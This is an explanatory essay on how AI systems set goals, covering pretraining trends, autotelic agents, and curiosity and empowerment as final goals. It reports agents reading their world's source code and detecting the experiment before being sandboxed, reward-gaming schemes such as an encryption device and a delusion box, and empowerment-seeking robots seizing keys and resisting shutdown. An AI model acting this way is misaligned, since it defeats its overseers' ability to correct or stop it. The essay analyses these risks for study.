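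Developers had seldom published such figures for their best models. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist released them, partly to help companies agree on safety limits. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes the loss as a shared measure. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. For METR, which evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A typical correct token therefore became about 2% more probable each year before the change and about 17% more probable each year after it.

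The figures up to 2025 look rather like the plateau in the forecast. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training. This could mean that scaling stopped working or that OpenAI stopped scaling. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) favours the second explanation, suggesting that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. gw treats this as the default hypothesis but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

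Anthropic's figures, which Kaplan (2026) released in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, fit that explanation fairly well. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was relatively flat, and that Anthropic's decline then sped up less clearly. The two companies used different test data, so their curves aren't directly comparable. The size of OpenAI's change is also uncertain, with METR's estimates ranging from four to ten times the earlier rate depending on how it fits the trend. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of measurement.

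On balance, the predicted plateau has not arrived. Pretraining was still improving in late 2026, and at OpenAI it was improving faster than before. This doesn't quite refute the forecast, which was about *scaling alone*, because developers also keep changing the data and the training methods. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate these effects on a small scale. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on different combinations. Better data made training about 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The data improved because people gathered wider samples of the web and filtered them better. So even pretraining, in which the model learns passively, has depended on people repeatedly choosing what the model should learn from.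 Hughes and colleagues thought a superhuman AI would have to make those choices for itself.

The other half of their forecast, that passive data would not be enough for superhuman AI, has more evidence behind it. A model's pretraining loss does not reflect what it learns from reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best scores on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and models that reason at length.

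Leading models now learn a great deal from their own attempts, which is part of what Hughes and colleagues recommended, but most of this training isn't open-ended. A model rewarded for correct answers to a fixed set of problems eventually masters them and has nothing more to learn from them. Absolute Zero and R-Zero avoid this by generating new problems, but the gains that Lorica and Epoch AI describe are evidence for reinforcement learning in general, not for the need for an endless supply of new problems. No one has shown that pretraining alone couldn't have reached the same level either, since the leading developers had no reason to rely on it once they had a second method that worked.

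Techkoll reports that METR saw no jump in the capability indices to match the sudden improvement in OpenAI's pretraining in 2026. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use extra tokens when answering, and that this skill can raise test scores while the loss hardly changes. If so, neither the indices nor the loss alone can show how much further passive data will take AI.

### Solving problems that people posed

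Mathematical results from 2026 test more directly whether AI can make discoveries that people could not. OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They also disproved the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions, which said that any smooth shape that can be stretched into a four-dimensional sphere can be stretched into one smoothly. Mathematicians had worked on both for decades. gw infers that the Navier–Stokes solution came from GPT-6.2 Astra or from an internal model with the same pretraining.

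People had posed both problems. Amayuelas and colleagues divide scientific research into finding answers to given questions and coming up with good questions, and write that developers of language-model agents have concentrated on answers. The 2026 results also concern answers, and show that an AI can surpass all previous human work on a problem it didn't choose. So an AI doesn't need to set its own final goals to make at least some discoveries that people had failed to make.

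The distinction between answering questions and asking them isn't absolute, because finding a long proof involves asking many smaller questions. A mathematician who wants to show that a fluid can reach infinite speed has to decide which special flow to study, which quantities to track and which simpler statement to try first. An AI that solves the problem has to make similar choices. It sets instrumental goals in doing so, but somebody else has still chosen the overall goal.

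One such proof, however astonishing, can't make a model open-ended, because the definition applies to a series of artifacts. Mathematicians would have to keep finding later proofs harder to predict, and also find that studying the earlier ones helped predict them. A few results within a year are consistent with this pattern but can't establish it. The definition also doesn't depend on who chooses the topics, so mathematicians and AI models together might form an open-ended system even if people ask all the questions. The novelty would then come partly from the people. They aren't likely to run out of questions soon, since a solved problem usually suggests others.

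A better test of the models themselves would be to let them pose conjectures as well as prove them. Researchers could mix the models' conjectures with human ones, hide the authorship, and see which ones mathematicians chose to work on and whether they learned anything from the work. If the models' conjectures did as well as the human ones year after year, that would be strong evidence of open-endedness. If they soon became repetitive or pointless, the models would still depend on people for worthwhile questions, even if they could answer every question they were given.

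Mathematics is also an unusually favourable subject. A computer can check a formal proof at once, so a model can try an enormous number of ideas and keep only the correct ones. In most sciences, testing an idea takes an experiment, which requires time and materials. An AI can't test everything in those fields, so it has more reason to choose its questions well.

### When people can no longer learn from the AI

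Hughes and colleagues say that the observers who matter most are human, which creates a difficulty for their claim that open-endedness is essential to superhuman AI. An average Go player already can't learn much from the strongest versions of a Go program, so those versions are not open-ended for that player. If an AI became so advanced that its scientific work was equally baffling to everyone, it would stop being open-ended for human observers, but it would still be superhuman, and more obviously so than before. Open-endedness for human observers therefore can't be essential to superhuman AI.

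One could defend the claim by changing the observer. The definition allows a system to observe itself, and Hughes and colleagues suggest that an AI with a better memory than people might find its own work novel and learnable long after people had stopped following it. This avoids the problem of human limits, but the more an AI knows about a subject, the less its own work can surprise it. An AI that had worked out perfect play in Go would be the best player in the world, but it would find nothing new in any version of itself. It would no longer be open-ended in Go, either for average players or for itself.

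Understanding is a matter of degree, and it depends heavily on what the observer is trying to predict. If a computer has checked a proof too long for any mathematician to follow, a mathematician can still learn that the theorem is true, use it, and get better at guessing which related statements are true. A series of such theorems might therefore remain learnable if the loss is based on the statements, but might not if it is based on how the proofs work. People can also extend their reach by finding simpler ways to express what they know. Calculus was once at the limit of what leading mathematicians could understand, and students now learn it at school. Hughes and colleagues argue that human technology has stayed open-ended for humans only because people keep compressing knowledge into a form that they can remember collectively.

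They respond mainly by treating the loss of understanding as a fault that designers should prevent. They argue that human observers must remain able to learn from any open-ended system worth building, both for it to be useful and for it to be safe (a later section covers the safety problems). An AI that explained each discovery well enough for people to anticipate the next would meet this standard. But the standard describes the superhuman AI that people should want, and developers could build a superhuman AI that fails it.

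## What the designer still decides

A system can produce goals that nobody foresaw even though a person decided what makes a goal worth pursuing. Whether the goals are the system's own doing therefore depends on which decision one has in mind. For the joystick robot of Forestier and colleagues, there are four:

- the *selection criterion* (mainly learning progress)
- the *goal space* (the paths along which the 15 tracked things might move)
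- the *choice of the next goal* (moving the ball along one particular path)
- the *judgement of success* (how close the ball came to that path)

People can set any of these or leave it to the system. The table below shows who decides what in five systems. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, a goal is the next feature that an agent tries to add to its own code.

| System | Selection criterion | Goal space | Next goal | Judgement of success |
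|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game player rewarded for curiosity | People: prediction error | None | None | None |
| Joystick robot | People: mainly learning progress | People: paths of tracked objects | Robot | Robot, using a distance measure that people wrote |
| Absolute Zero, which sets and solves puzzles | People: a reward for puzzles the solver rarely gets right | People: three kinds of programming puzzle | Model | Python, which people chose as the checker |
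| Darwin Gödel Machine | People: mainly scores on coding tests | Mostly open: changes to the agent's own code | Agent, following a handwritten procedure | People's choice of coding tests |
| Island agents | Nobody wrote one | Mostly open: whatever the agent can describe and the island allows | Agent | Agent |

Designers hand over the choice of the next goal more readily than any other decision. All four systems with goals choose the next one themselves, but only the island agents do so without a human-written selection criterion.

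The same pattern holds beyond these five. Cloos and colleagues observe that earlier curious and autotelic agents still rely on an engineered signal, such as novelty or learning progress, to define what counts as development. Colas and colleagues consider an autotelic agent more advanced the more of its goal-setting it learns, but even a very advanced one could choose what to practise using a formula that someone else wrote.

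### New goals for a standing aim

In most of these systems, agents generate new goals that serve an aim set by the designer. For example, agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine invented features such as more precise editing tools. These are instrumental goals, which matter to the search because they help to solve coding problems.

The joystick robot's goals are instrumental in a less familiar way. Because the robot ranks goals by learning progress, it benefits from getting better at a goal, and the goal is no longer useful once the robot succeeds every time. A scaffold, by contrast, is useful to a builder once it is finished. The robot is more like a student who solves exercises to improve at algebra and doesn't need the answers.

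An autotelic agent's goals are final for its policy but instrumental for the system as a whole. In a goal-conditioned robot arm, for example, nothing in the policy refers to learning progress, so within a single attempt the goal works like a final one. The part of the system that picks goals uses the same goal as a means to learning progress and drops it when progress stops.

### When the evaluation changes during the run

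The Red Queen Gödel Machine of Iacob and colleagues changes its evaluation during the search by evolving AI reviewers along with the writers whose papers they score.

A new reviewer can take over only if it scores better than the old one on a fixed set of papers that people have accepted or rejected. If the system's estimate of each reviewer's score is within η of the true value, the new reviewer's true score can be at most 2η below the old one's, because the system might overrate the new reviewer by η and underrate the old one by η. For example, if the estimates are accurate to 2 percentage points, a replacement can lower the true score by at most 4 points.

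The way success is judged therefore changes during the run, but the standard for choosing a reviewer stays the same. People set that standard instead of judging individual papers. They supply no correct answers for the writer's own papers, so the system can identify the best writer only according to the reviewer in use at the time.

The reviewer that was also rewarded for rejecting AI-written papers accepted 31% of the best evolved writer's papers, far fewer than the reviewer from the comparison search did. It still matched the human decisions on the fixed set 80% of the time. The researchers added the reward for rejection, but the search produced the papers it applied to, so nobody chose exactly how strict the reviewer would become.

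An evaluation can change without any choice by the system. In another experiment, Iacob and colleagues had agents write reward functions for a four-legged robot that was learning to walk. The researchers designed the task to get harder, with larger and larger obstacles in the robot's path as the search went on. All five searches produced reward functions that could also teach the robot to jump, compared with three of five when the task stayed the same.

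A designer could also let the system rewrite the rule for replacing reviewers, but the system would then need another standard for judging the new rule. Without a fixed standard at some level, the reviewers and writers could drift together towards papers that only they rated highly. Iacob and colleagues use the human decisions partly to guard against this kind of drift, which other researchers have found in models that reward themselves.

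### When nobody wrote the criterion

Some of the island agents set themselves targets that their world gave them no reason to prefer. Agent 6 tried to reach a height of 30 units, a number with no significance on the island. Agent 13 set out to put a cube on each of the eleven hills in one session and called this the "Grand Slam".

Agent 12 had its own rule for selecting goals, which was to always draw a new figure. It could have dropped this rule at any time, whereas the joystick robot can't stop ranking goals by learning progress.

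Cloos and colleagues do not identify the mechanism that led Agent 12 to adopt its rule. Describing the agents as curious probably doesn't explain their activities in general, since removing that description made no clear difference. The model may have one stable preference that ranks its activities, or several that vary with the situation. Until somebody finds out, there is no good basis for calling these agents' goals either final or instrumental.

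The researchers still influenced the goals without writing a criterion. The range of activities depended so much on the language model that choosing a model was in effect a decision about goals, even though nobody could have predicted the activities from that choice.

The researchers also narrowed the goal space. In early runs, some agents read the source code that defined their world, or interacted with other runs of the experiment they came across. Agents also inferred from the surrounding folders that they were in an experiment and began writing notes about what it was testing. The researchers then confined each agent to a *sandbox*, an isolated part of the computer where it could reach only its own files and its island. This restriction is part of the reason the agents climbed hills and drew butterflies.

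### Socher's case for control

Richard Socher's company, Recursive, is trying to build AI that improves itself. In a talk in San Francisco on December 7, he said the company believes it has enough control because "we define the rewards, we define the environments" in which the AI improves itself (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Richard Socher’s startup is teaching AI to build itself*).

This description fits most of the systems in the table. People wrote the selection criterion in four of the five and supplied at least the starting environment in all five. The description doesn't fit the island agents, which had no reward, and it is less accurate for OMNI-EPIC. There, a language model writes both the simulated worlds and the reward functions, and people decide only how the model should do this.

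The larger difficulty is that a person can write a criterion without knowing what will satisfy it. Burda and colleagues wrote the entire formula that rewarded their agent for prediction errors, and the agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In the same talk, Socher said that if a company tells an AI to raise its customer-satisfaction score, the quickest way is to build a million bots that call the service line and give top ratings. If told that the ratings must come from real customers, the AI in his example offers a $1,000 gift certificate for each call.

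People can also define an environment without knowing everything agents can do in it. The island's creators learned this when their agents began throwing blocks in mid-jump.

Socher's argument is more convincing if control means being able to make corrections. The company in his story could see what had gone wrong and add the condition about real customers. Researchers who find a fault in a coding test can also replace the test and run the search again. This works only if they notice the fault and the system cannot change the criterion itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as future work, letting the Darwin Gödel Machine modify its own rule for choosing parents and the way its archive works. The control Socher describes therefore depends on the system's design, and some researchers want to relax it.

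Socher also expects market pressure to help, since a company that had spent billions on a badly misaligned AI would turn it off. Lichtenberg adds that this assumes the company would still be able to turn it off.

### The argument from biological autonomy

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that a system has its own goals only if it has to keep itself in existence, as living things do. On this view, none of the systems in the table has its own goals, however many decisions the designer hands over.

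Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, begin with a thermostat, which an observer can describe as trying to keep a room warm, although this aim comes from its designers. In their view, adding an internal signal doesn't change this. They discuss a robot with two inputs that stand for hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but only an observer takes one of them to mean thirst, and nothing is at stake for the robot. They quote the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo, who wrote that a robot "cares about what it is doing" only in a figurative sense. A reward for learning progress presumably wouldn't give a robot aims of its own either, since it is another signal that engineers added and named.

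Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, argues that living things have goals of their own because they make themselves, which robots don't do. A cell makes the proteins and fats that form its membranes and the machinery that moves substances in and out. These maintain the conditions the cell needs to make more proteins and fats, and if the process stops, the cell dies. Biologists call this self-manufacture *autopoiesis*. According to Jaeger, it gives every organism a goal that nobody assigned, staying alive, and other goals, such as swimming towards food, serve that one. A program's instructions, objectives and data come from outside, so he concludes that its goals do too.

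Jaeger accepts that a program can select among tasks or objective functions without direct human intervention, so he can agree that the joystick robot picks its next goal. His claim is about where the criterion for that choice comes from, and most of the table supports him on this point.

The island agents are harder for Jaeger to explain. He writes that even the smartest language model cannot set its own goals, because people programmed it for a task such as completing phrases. But the task of completing phrases doesn't specify that an agent should build a tower or cancel a juggling record. He also lists "autonomously defining and adjusting goals" among the abilities that algorithms can't deal with. This looks wrong as a claim about behaviour after the island experiment. It could still be true in the stronger sense that nothing the agents did mattered to them, which a behavioural experiment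 can't settle.

An outside origin also can't disqualify a goal, because the preferences of organisms have outside origins too. A bacterium did not choose to prefer sugar to poison. Colas and colleagues similarly note that people's drive to acquire skills came from an evolutionary process that favoured reproduction. Jaeger could reply that evolution is not an agent with purposes, and that a bacterium maintains itself now, whatever its history. That reply is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on self-maintenance rather than on where the goals came from.

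Self-maintenance does separate organisms from every system in the table. Nothing happens to the joystick robot if it misses the ball, and an island agent that walks off the edge reappears at its starting point. The Darwin Gödel Machine looks a little closer to an organism, because its agents write the code of their successors, and an agent that can no longer edit code leaves no successors. But its language model, computers and coding tests all come from outside the system. This fits Jaeger's distinction between algorithms, whose instructions and surroundings are fixed in advance, and organisms, which produce the constraints they operate under.

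The OpenLife agents had more at stake than any of these because they had to pay for their own computing. But the researchers decided what counted as death, and gave the agents an income when they didn't earn enough.

The theory of self-maintenance is better at explaining what kind of system can have goals than at showing that all of the system's goals come from the need to survive. People climb mountains and take up chess, and neither is much use for staying alive. Jaeger mentions self-sacrifice as an exception to the goal of survival and explains most cases by benefits to relatives or other members of the species, but he recognises that suicide doesn't fit.

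These writers also disagree about whether people could build a machine with goals of its own. Froese and Ziemke treat it as a difficult engineering problem, and propose that the machine must produce and maintain itself and adapt its behaviour to keep doing so. Jaeger is much more sceptical. He grants that programs can imitate self-manufacture, and cites simulations in which operations rewrite the program's own rules. But he thinks any such simulation would leave something out, because software is separate from the hardware it runs on, whereas a cell's genes help to make the machinery that reads them. He expects that if anyone creates general AI, it will come from a biological laboratory. In *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024), Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues likewise hold that agency is "fundamentally not computational". Someone who thinks the right organisation is enough, whatever it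 is made of, has no reason to rule out programs, and could count one as having its own goals if it really had to keep itself running.

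## Curiosity and empowerment as final goals

Engineers usually want curiosity as a means of helping an agent find rewards it would otherwise miss. People mostly treat knowledge as a means too. According to *maximal curiousity is not useful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the most common reason to care about truth is that it helps us make useful predictions. Its contrasting example is a child who loves dinosaurs and learns about them for no further purpose.

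Suppose a very capable AI, like that child, had learning as its final goal. Whether people would be safe depends on what counts as learning for the AI, and on whether leaving people alive and well is a good way for it to learn more.

### Schmidhuber's hopeful case

Schmidhuber gives the most detailed reason for optimism. His curious agent seeks compression progress, the number of bits it saves when it finds a new pattern in what it has observed. Newton's law of gravity saves many bits because one short formula covers falling apples and much else. General relativity saves additional bits by explaining small deviations from Newton's predictions. He explains art the same way, so an agent with this drive would do science and have a reason to seek out art, even if nobody had taught it to value either.

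People produce a lot of science and art, so the agent might want to keep them around. This last step is the weakest, because an agent that had learned to predict people well would make no further progress on them and lose interest. It would also turn away from patterns that are harder to learn than others, so it might neglect people if it could learn more easily from galaxies or prime numbers.

### Yudkowsky's encryption machine

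Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies AI risk, heard Schmidhuber recommend this goal for advanced AI at an early Singularity Summit. In MIRI's 2016 talk *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky recalls objecting from the audience that building a device that encrypts a stream of 1s and 0s and later reveals the key would satisfy the goal far better than doing science.

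Suppose the device encrypts a million 1s with a secret key of 256 bits. Without the key, the output looks like static, and the agent needs about a million bits to store it. Then the device displays the key. The agent can now replace the whole record with a short program meaning "a million 1s, encrypted with this key". If that program takes 5,000 bits, the agent earns a reward of 995,000. The device picks a new key and starts again. (It has to pick the keys itself, because an agent that already knew the key would see through the output at once and make no progress.)

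Schmidhuber's formula gives no reward for ordinary static, but Yudkowsky's device produces static that becomes compressible on schedule. The device works only on agents that can't break its cipher by trying every key, but people couldn't realistically build an agent that can.

Compression progress would be hard to patch with a rule against rewarding data from devices that the agent has built. The rule would have to exclude the encryption device but allow devices like particle accelerators, which scientists build to learn from. Yudkowsky expects such patches to fail in general, because a more capable AI will look for the best strategy that the patch still allows.

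The example refutes the claim that an agent would get the most compression progress from science and art. It doesn't show that an AI trained on this reward would build the device, since the AI would have to think of the idea and care about the reward itself. But much simpler agents have already found their own versions of the device, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, argues more broadly that simple designs won't ensure a good outcome and that an AI should learn human values in detail. The paper appeared in a volume that Schmidhuber co-edited.

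### Musk's claim and the replies

Elon Musk made a similar proposal in 2023 for his new company, xAI. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him as wanting a "maximally curious" AI and expecting it to favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", as Earth is more interesting than Mars. He called this the best idea he had for making AI safe. He preferred it to programming morality because someone would have to decide whose morality to use, and because an AI that has learned what is good might flip to the opposite.

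Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that the flies usually suffer for it. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might learn what it wanted about happy people and move on, as researchers did after building colonies of contented rats. It might find it more efficient to scan everyone and study simulations, or discover that the most complex thing about people is how their fingerprints form.

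Each of these cases shows that being interested in people is different from caring about them. A purely curious AI would value people only for what it can still learn from them, weighed against what it could learn by using the same matter and energy in another way. A patient AI might leave a living civilisation alone because it keeps producing new things to study. That might protect humanity's existence for a while, but the AI would have no reason to prefer peace to war, since it can learn from both.

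*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies the same reasoning to an AI that values truth above all. It argues that keeping people healthy and free is not an efficient way to turn resources into truths.

Alexander also objects that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. If developers rewarded an AI for acting curious, it might explore jungles and send probes to Neptune, but an AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system could behave the same way. Once powerful enough, that AI could reach perfect knowledge by emptying the solar system, because no atoms would be left to locate.

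Alexander acknowledges that the objection applies to any goal, but he thinks curiosity makes the consequences worse. If an AI follows orders, its owner can tell it to be curious and then tell it to stop. An AI built to be curious above all has no reason to obey an order to stop. Alexander sympathises with Musk's reluctance to impose one group's morality, but points out that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal and couldn't undo that choice. A curious AI could also flip to the opposite goal and come to prefer boring moon dust to cities.

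The behaviour of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025 gave some evidence of how hard it is to install such a goal. According to the supplement to the book, xAI instructed Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk described it as "too eager to please and be manipulated" and considered retraining it on cleaner data. Grok was a chatbot answering users, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what an AI that really had curiosity as its final goal would do.

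Musk's later remarks are about whether to build powerful AI and who will control it, and they don't answer Alexander's objections. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) reports that he gave that advice in a July 2026 interview, recorded the day before OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped control during a security test. In August he explained why his company had to build powerful AI before others did, but Landymore (2026) could not follow the explanation, as described in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*. TMTPost's *马斯克最新访谈*, an account of an October interview, describes him as deeply wary of the danger to human survival, although his own early actions helped to speed AI up.

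### Agents that seek only knowledge

Theorists have studied idealised agents whose only goal is knowledge. The computer scientist Laurent Orseau introduced two main kinds, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) compares them. Both assign a probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and update these probabilities after each observation. They have unlimited computing power, so no one could build them, but they show what a definition of curiosity implies for an agent with no other goals or practical limits.

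The *entropy-seeking* agent values an observation of probability p at −log₂ p bits, so it prefers improbable observations. The *information-seeking* agent values an observation by its information gain, which measures how much the observation changes the agent's beliefs about which environment it is in. If the environment contains no randomness, the two agents behave alike.

Entropy-seeking and information-seeking agents respond differently to randomness. *AIXIjs* (2017) put both kinds in a simulated grid with a tile next to the starting point that produced random patterns. The entropy-seeking agents stayed and watched the tile, while the information-seeking agent ignored it and explored. If the tile chooses among 1,024 equally likely patterns, each look is worth 10 bits to an entropy-seeking agent, while finding out whether a corridor turns left or right is worth at most about 1 bit.

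An ideal information-seeking agent would not fall for Yudkowsky's device either. If it knows how the device works, the only thing left to learn is the key, so it can gain at most 256 bits however long the encrypted stream is. But this protection depends on unlimited computing power, which a real approximation of the agent would not have.

A related worry is that an agent might feed itself false observations. In 2011 Mark Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace what it observes with anything it chooses. They argued that an agent seeking reward would use the box to show itself rewards, one with a goal defined by its observations would make the goal appear achieved, and one seeking correct predictions would show itself something easy to predict. Only the knowledge-seeking agent would not use the box to delude itself, because it would learn nothing from observations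 it had chosen.

This is an advantage of curiosity as a goal, since the agent has to keep interacting with the world. It may be a disadvantage for people, however, because an agent that wants knowledge has a reason to investigate everything, including them, while one that deludes itself might need little more than a power supply. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that knowledge-seeking agents don't have to balance exploration against anything else. They would therefore have no other goal that could make them hold back from a harmful experiment.

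### Why thorough exploration is dangerous

In 2008, Schmidhuber argued for building curiosity into agents, but explicitly set aside the possibility that it might "kill the cat". Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that under certain conditions curiosity will destroy or incapacitate the agent.

Their theorem is about agents that explore to find reward. Such an agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer could simulate, it eventually does as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. This standard is easy in one respect, because an agent that has fallen into a pit meets it by doing as well as anyone could at the bottom.

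The theorem rests on these conditions:

- **The agent can't rule out any computable environment in advance.** It has to take seriously even a world where jumping off a cliff has been fatal for others but would bring endless reward on the next attempt.
- **The real environment contains no "heaven".** No course of action leads to nearly maximal reward forever. If one did, the agent might settle there and stop exploring.
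- **Mistakes can be permanent.** Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent can always get back to any earlier state. Cohen and colleagues drop this assumption, because it removes all real danger.

The proof first shows that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it has pressed a red button nine times and decides never to press it again. One possible environment behaves like the real one until the tenth press and then gives maximal reward forever. If the agent were in that environment, it would never find out and so never become optimal. The same reasoning applies after any number of presses, and to any sequence of actions that a program could describe, as long as the agent keeps getting the opportunity to try it.

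Now suppose that each press has a 1% chance of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving n presses is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after 100 presses and less than one in 20,000 after 1,000. Because the agent keeps pressing the button, with probability 1 it will eventually either be destroyed or lose every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome being *incapacitated*, since an advanced agent in the real world that can't even destroy itself must have lost a great many abilities.

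The theorem applies not only to self-destruction but to any event definable from what the agent does and observes, presumably including the agent causing a disaster for people. Eventually, either the event happens or the agent permanently loses the ability to cause it. However, the theorem gives no timescale, and the result would not matter in practice if this took a trillion years.

An agent can avoid this problem by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward across all computable environments, may stop exploring. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other either gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever, and the agent initially considers these two cases equally likely. Trying the second action at the start is worthwhile, because there is a 25% chance that it already gives 1.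 If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give a reward drops to 1 in 103. With each further attempt, the agent would give up about a tenth of the total value of its future rewards, so it sensibly stops. It may miss the larger reward, but it doesn't have to try everything.

Cohen and colleagues also propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. The more Mentee expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. In the long run it performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never hands over control. Mentee is only as safe as its mentor, who must avoid dangerous actions but need not be able to recognise them all.

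The theorem's agents seek reward, so it doesn't directly describe an AI that values knowledge for its own sake. But it shows that the danger comes from exploring without limit, whatever the motive. An AI that was curious but also cared about other things could decide, as AIXI does, that some questions aren't worth the risk of answering.

### Empowerment

Some researchers give agents a different intrinsic goal, which makes them avoid traps. *Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it will later observe. Alexander Klyubin and co-workers introduced the measure in 2005. In the form given by *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021), the empowerment of a state s is

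𝔈(s) = max I(A; S′ | s), with the maximum taken over all ways p(a) of choosing actions.

Here A is the agent's action and S′ is what it observes next. The *mutual information* I is the number of bits that the observation provides about the action. Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a telephone line. An agent has high empowerment if it could send many bits through the world to its own future sensors. The formula also works when A is a sequence of actions.

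If nothing is random, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Take a robot on a five-by-five grid that observes its own position and can stay put or move one cell up, down, left or right.

| Position | Cells within one step | Empowerment | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
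| Middle of a side | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Locked in a single cell | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment goes to the centre and avoids places where someone could lock it in. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) emphasises that empowerment depends on what the robot could do, not on what it does, so the robot may then do nothing. The curious agents, by contrast, have to keep moving to find something new. Outside such small worlds, calculating empowerment takes so much computation that engineers normally use approximations.

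### Why empowerment resembles power

If the robot is next to an open door and can either stay or go through, it has two possible outcomes and so 1 bit of empowerment. If a person locks the door at random half the time, the robot's empowerment falls to 0.32 bits, because ending up where it started could mean either that it chose to stay or that the door was locked. If the person always locks the door, its empowerment falls to 0. The robot can restore its full bit by taking the key from the person. Its goal thus gives it a reason to remove other people's control over its options, even though nobody programmed it to seek the key or oppose the person.

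The off switch is a more serious case, because a robot that maximises its own empowerment and looks far enough ahead would try to stop anyone from switching it off. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) notes that empowerment is zero when every action leads to the same next state, as is the case for a robot that is switched off. Many goals give an AI some reason to gain power as a means (a later section examines this argument), but for this kind of agent influence is the final goal, so it never has enough and has no reason to give any back.

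Empowerment is still not quite the same as power over people, because the agent counts only effects that it can observe. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this explicit with a "sensor" that selects the parts of the future the agent seeks to control. The choice of sensor can change the result completely. A robot with a 50-key keyboard and a private screen can produce 50 different observations with one keystroke, or 5.6 bits, which is more than it gets from one step anywhere on the grid. It might therefore prefer staying at the keyboard to ruling a country. This resembles Yudkowsky's encryption device. A designer couldn't rely on this preference for safety, because the robot would still have a reason to protect the keyboard and its own power supply.

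### Empowering people instead

An engineer can also reward a robot for someone else's empowerment. If the robot has been locking the door at random, it can raise the person's empowerment from 0.32 bits to 1 bit by leaving the door open. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) mentions earlier proposals to use empowerment this way to make robots protect and respond to the people they work with.

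*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) defines a person's empowerment under a given robot policy by averaging over what the robot might do. An unpredictable robot therefore leaves the person with less control, even if it is designed to help. The formula doesn't include the person's goals, so the robot doesn't have to infer them. This is the idea's main attraction, but it is also a weakness, because a door to a broom cupboard counts for as much as a door to a hospital. The paper measures empowerment in total bits to compare it with log₂ N, the number of bits needed to pick out one of N equally likely goals. Someone with eight possible goals needs 3 bits of control, because 2 bits are only enough to choose among four outcomes.

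Experiments in 2025 gave mixed results. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* trained a coding assistant to fill in the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer had a decision to make. Programmers in a small study preferred it to a comparison assistant, partly because it made fewer unwanted suggestions. *When Empowerment Disempowers* tested assistants in simulated grids with more than one person. An assistant that maximised one person's empowerment could sharply reduce another's. Rewarding the assistant for both people's empowerment reduced this problem, but the first person then did less well.

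## Safety problems of open-ended systems

Curiosity and empowerment are risky as final goals because of what a capable AI might do to satisfy them. Open-endedness adds another problem, because designers can't check a system's products in advance if they can't foresee them.

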